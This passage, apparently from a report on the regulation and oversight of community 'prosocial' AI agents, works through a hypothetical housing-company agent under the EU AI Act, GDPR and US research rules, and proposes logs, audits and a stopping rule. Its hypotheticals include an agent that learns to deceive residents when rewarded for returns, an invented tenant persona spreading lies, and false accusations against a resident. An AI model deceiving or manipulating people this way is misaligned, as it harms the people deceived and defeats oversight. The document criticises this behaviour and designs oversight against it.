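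The model provider's share of responsibility depends on what went wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, identifies the supplier by first finding the component through which the harm came. The false claim about the ladder came from the company's own records, so no outside supplier was involved. The remark about Leila's character came from the model, so its provider bears some responsibility, especially if the model often invents such things.

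The lenders should have asked Leila before dropping her, but each made only a small mistake. The moderators' mistake was worse, because they removed her only public reply. The ethics committee gave good advice, but once the company had rejected that advice, the university could have refused to take part.

EU law also focuses on the company. The European Commission regards the deployer as whoever decides whether, why and how to use an AI system, even if someone else has technical control. Employees who follow the company's instructions are not separate deployers, and neither is a platform that merely carries AI-generated messages. Platforms may still have some responsibility. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a platform built for AI agents makes a safety decision when it lets them interact without moderation, and that courts could review this decision like any other. The argument is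 weaker for a chat service used mostly by people.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must be met:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
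- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must as a result decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

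There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

A provider's good intentions are no defence. The Commission says, for example, that a well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise and causes a heart attack may break the law even if its provider wanted to make people healthier. The manipulation does not have to be intentional either. If the housing company rewards its agent for getting tools back and the agent learns to deceive people without being told to, the system may meet the second condition.

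The ban covers harm to "another person", so unlike the disclosure duty in Article 50, it can also protect someone the agent never contacted, such as Leila if she suffers because an agent deceived lenders.

Significant harm is the condition that most prosocial agents are least likely to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and whether small harms add up. Leila's €90 and six weeks without help probably don't amount to significant harm, though her bad back strengthens her case. Her case would be much stronger if she had depended on a neighbour to bring her medicine.

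The Commission allows a chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because better health outweighs the temporary discomfort. The smokers who bear that discomfort also get the benefit, so the example does not support a deployer who argues that harm to Leila is outweighed by her neighbours getting their ladders back sooner.

| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Significant harm | Banned? |
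|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts the agreed rules every Monday | No | No | No |
| Anna, the invented tenant, gets tools returned | Yes | Unlikely | Probably not |
| The agent wrongly accuses Leila | Doubtful, since the error was accidental | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Anna spreads lies about a disabled resident, who then misses her medicine | Yes | Yes | Probably |

An agent that improves cooperation can still breach Article 5(1)(a), but only by behaving very badly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and parts of it as highly subjective. An agent that deceives everyone in a building without serious consequences does not breach this ban.

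The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) may be a more realistic danger, and it requires neither deception nor significant harm. It covers systems that rate people on their social behaviour or personality, where the rating leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or based on data from an unrelated context. The company would take a considerable legal risk if it used late returns to decide whose lease to renew. An agent that cut someone off from all help because of one ladder might also breach the ban.

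### Data protection and platform law

Data protection law would probably help Leila most. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and the housing company told nine people something false about her. She can demand a correction, which the company must normally pass on to everyone who received the false information. She can also claim compensation for financial loss and distress, though she would have to prove the damage.

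The GDPR also restricts *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people. In particular, it limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This limit might apply to the company even if lenders make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on the score. It is unclear whether losing access to ladders is a significant enough effect. The Future of Privacy Forum considers "significant effect" a broader idea than the "significant harm" in Article 5 of the AI Act, so an agent might breach the GDPR without breaching that article.

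The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks that their ranking systems and content moderation pose to society, reduce those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. A prosocial agent that such a platform ran across its whole network would belong in that assessment.

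The rules for platforms would hardly affect the residents' app. They mostly exempt small companies, and a group that people can join only with someone's approval doesn't normally count as a public platform.

### Research rules, and who escapes them

In the United States, the Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A review board must approve most such studies on people, and can suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm. Leila could count as a research subject even if the agent never wrote to her, because the rule covers studies in which researchers manipulate a person's environment and collect information about that person.

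A company that compares two versions of an agent to see which works better in its own app isn't seeking generalisable knowledge, and usually has no federal funding. It can therefore run the same experiment as a university without asking an ethics committee. American consumer law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, but doesn't require anyone to review the plan beforehand.

| Deployer | Ethics review | EU AI Act | Data protection law |
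|---|---|---|---|
| US university with federal funding | Required | Not for American members | Depends on the state |
| US company testing its own product | Not required | Not for American members | Depends on the state |
| EU university | Depends on national and university rules | Excluded if the system is solely for research | Applies |
| EU company using a language model | Not required | Applies | Applies |
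| EU company using a simple script | Not required | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| EU volunteer running an agent as a hobby | Not required | No duties as a deployer | Usually applies on an open forum |

The most worrying case in the EU is a company that uses a simple script, because such scripts produced some of the largest effects in the experiments.

The European Commission confirms that the AI Act's research exclusion lets researchers study people's responses to subliminal or deceptive AI despite the ban in Article 5, as long as they follow ethical standards and other laws. Ethics review therefore has to provide much of the oversight for covert academic studies that the AI Act provides for companies. In Zurich, the review was only advisory, so the researchers could ignore it.

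### Fines and enforcement

| Law | Highest fine for a company | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 50 | €15 million or 3% | National market surveillance authorities |
| GDPR | €20 million or 4% | National data protection authorities |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | National coordinators, and the European Commission for the largest platforms |

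Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the maximum fine, except that under the AI Act the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. If the housing company is one of these and has a yearly turnover of €20 million, it could pay up to €1.4 million for breaching Article 5. A university that breaks the Common Rule pays no fine, but could lose federal research money.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, including Leila, can complain to the authority. A fine would go to the state, so she would have to seek compensation under other laws. A new EU directive on defective products covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies only to damage such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm and loss of property, so it wouldn't cover lost favours. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in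 2025.

### What platforms and AI developers forbid

Companies' own rules are stricter than the law in some ways. In 2025, X's developer policy required anyone running a bot through its programming interface to state clearly what the account was and who was responsible for it. Discord, where many communities run bots, has long forbidden people to automate ordinary user accounts, so an agent there has to use a marked bot account. Reddit's general rules forbid misleading impersonation and require users to follow each community's own rules, and Anna would have broken all three companies' rules.

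AI developers restrict how customers may use their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its services to manipulate or deceive people, to score them on their social behaviour, or to automate high-stakes decisions about housing without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required agents that interact with the public to disclose that they are AI. It also prohibited rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent. A company whose agent secretly ranks borrowers could therefore lose access to the model. Developers revise these policies often, so a deployer should check the current version before launch and whenever it changes.

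These rules apply to good causes as well as bad ones, and a company can enforce them immediately by closing an account. But the company decides whether to enforce them, and it may miss a breach, as Reddit did with some of the Zurich accounts. It can also exempt its own agents from the rules.

Model providers and deployers both have responsibilities that a ban in the terms of use doesn't remove. The European Commission expects providers to build in reasonable safeguards as well as forbid illegal uses. Deployers remain liable for a prohibited use whether or not the provider's terms excluded it.

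### An oversight plan

Most prosocial agents have little outside supervision under the law, so the company needs its own plan before launch. The plan should name one manager who is responsible for the agent, has the authority to switch it off without asking anyone, and has time each week to review what it has done. The arrangement fails if the manager's bonus depends on the agent's success, or if nobody takes over when the manager is on holiday.

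The company should also publish an entry for the agent in a public register. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of the algorithms they use, and a housing company could do the same on its website. The entry should give the agent's purpose, the model behind it, the data it uses, the responsible manager, the stopping rules and the end date. The company should update the entry before it releases a new version of the agent, because an outdated entry is of little use.

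The agent needs a log of everything it does. Each record should contain the message, its recipient, the data the agent relied on and the version of the instructions in force. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that without traceable records, harms that build up over many interactions remain invisible and victims have nobody to hold accountable. With a log, the company could trace Leila's trouble to the open loan in minutes and write to all nine lenders. But the log wouldn't show that two of the lenders had also stopped carrying her shopping. Because the log also details how residents treat each other, the company should restrict access to it and delete old records.

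An outside auditor should test the agent and check part of the log against what happened. The auditor must choose which records to check, because the company might pick flattering ones, and must check enough of them to catch rare errors. If 2% of the agent's accusations are false, an auditor who checks 50 has a 64% chance of finding a false one, and an auditor who checks 150 has a 95% chance. Auditors whom the company pays may go easy on it, so it would be better for the residents' association to choose them.

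Residents need a way to complain that is separate from any appeal against a sanction. They can complain only about messages they know about, so whenever the agent writes to others about someone, it should send that person a copy. Even then, the company shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong.

An ethics committee that can only advise is still useful, because it may notice problems the company has missed. The company would have more reason to follow its advice if their contract required the university to withdraw whenever the company rejected a safeguard the committee had recommended. The company could continue alone, but it could no longer describe the project as university research.

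### A stopping rule with numbers

The company should also decide in advance how many false accusations would make it stop the agent. Suppose the agent sends 400 accusations a month across the 20 buildings. Each month, the residents' association picks 40 at random, and someone asks both the lender and the borrower what happened. The company and the residents have agreed to tolerate 2% of accusations being false, but not 10%.

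They consider two rules, one that stops the agent if three or more of the 40 are false and one that waits for four. The chance of finding exactly *k* false accusations among 40, when a share *p* of all accusations are false, is:

C(40, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 40. If 2% are false, the chances of finding none, one and two are 44.6%, 36.4% and 14.5%. This leaves a 4.6% chance of finding three or more, so the stricter rule would have a 4.6% chance of stopping an acceptable agent in any one month.

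| Rule | Stops an acceptable agent (2% false) within six months | Stops an intolerable agent (10% false) in the first month | Stops an intolerable agent within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more false | 24% | 78% | 99% |
| Four or more false | 5% | 58% | 92% |

The first rule is better, although a company would probably prefer the second because a one-in-four chance of stopping an acceptable agent looks high. An intolerable agent makes 40 false accusations a month. Under the first rule, it would run for 1.3 months on average and falsely accuse about 51 people, compared with 1.7 months and about 69 people under the second. If the company stops an acceptable agent by mistake, residents only have to chase up their own ladders for a few weeks while someone investigates. The company should also stop the agent at once if anyone loses urgent help because of it, whatever the monthly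 sample shows.

In a single building, the agent might make only five accusations a month, which is too few for this kind of rule. The owner could have someone check each accusation before it goes out, and stop the agent after a second false one gets through.

A stopping rule can fail if the people checking accept a lender's faulty memory, or if the company relabels false accusations as "data entry issues" and leaves them out of the count. The company may also ignore the rule. So the residents' association should count the false accusations itself and be able to switch the agent off.

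Finally, the agent should have an end date, after which it stops unless residents vote to keep it. A company may be tempted to count silence as a vote in favour, or to hold the vote once everyone is used to the agent. It would be fairer to switch the agent off for a month and then ask residents whether they want it back.
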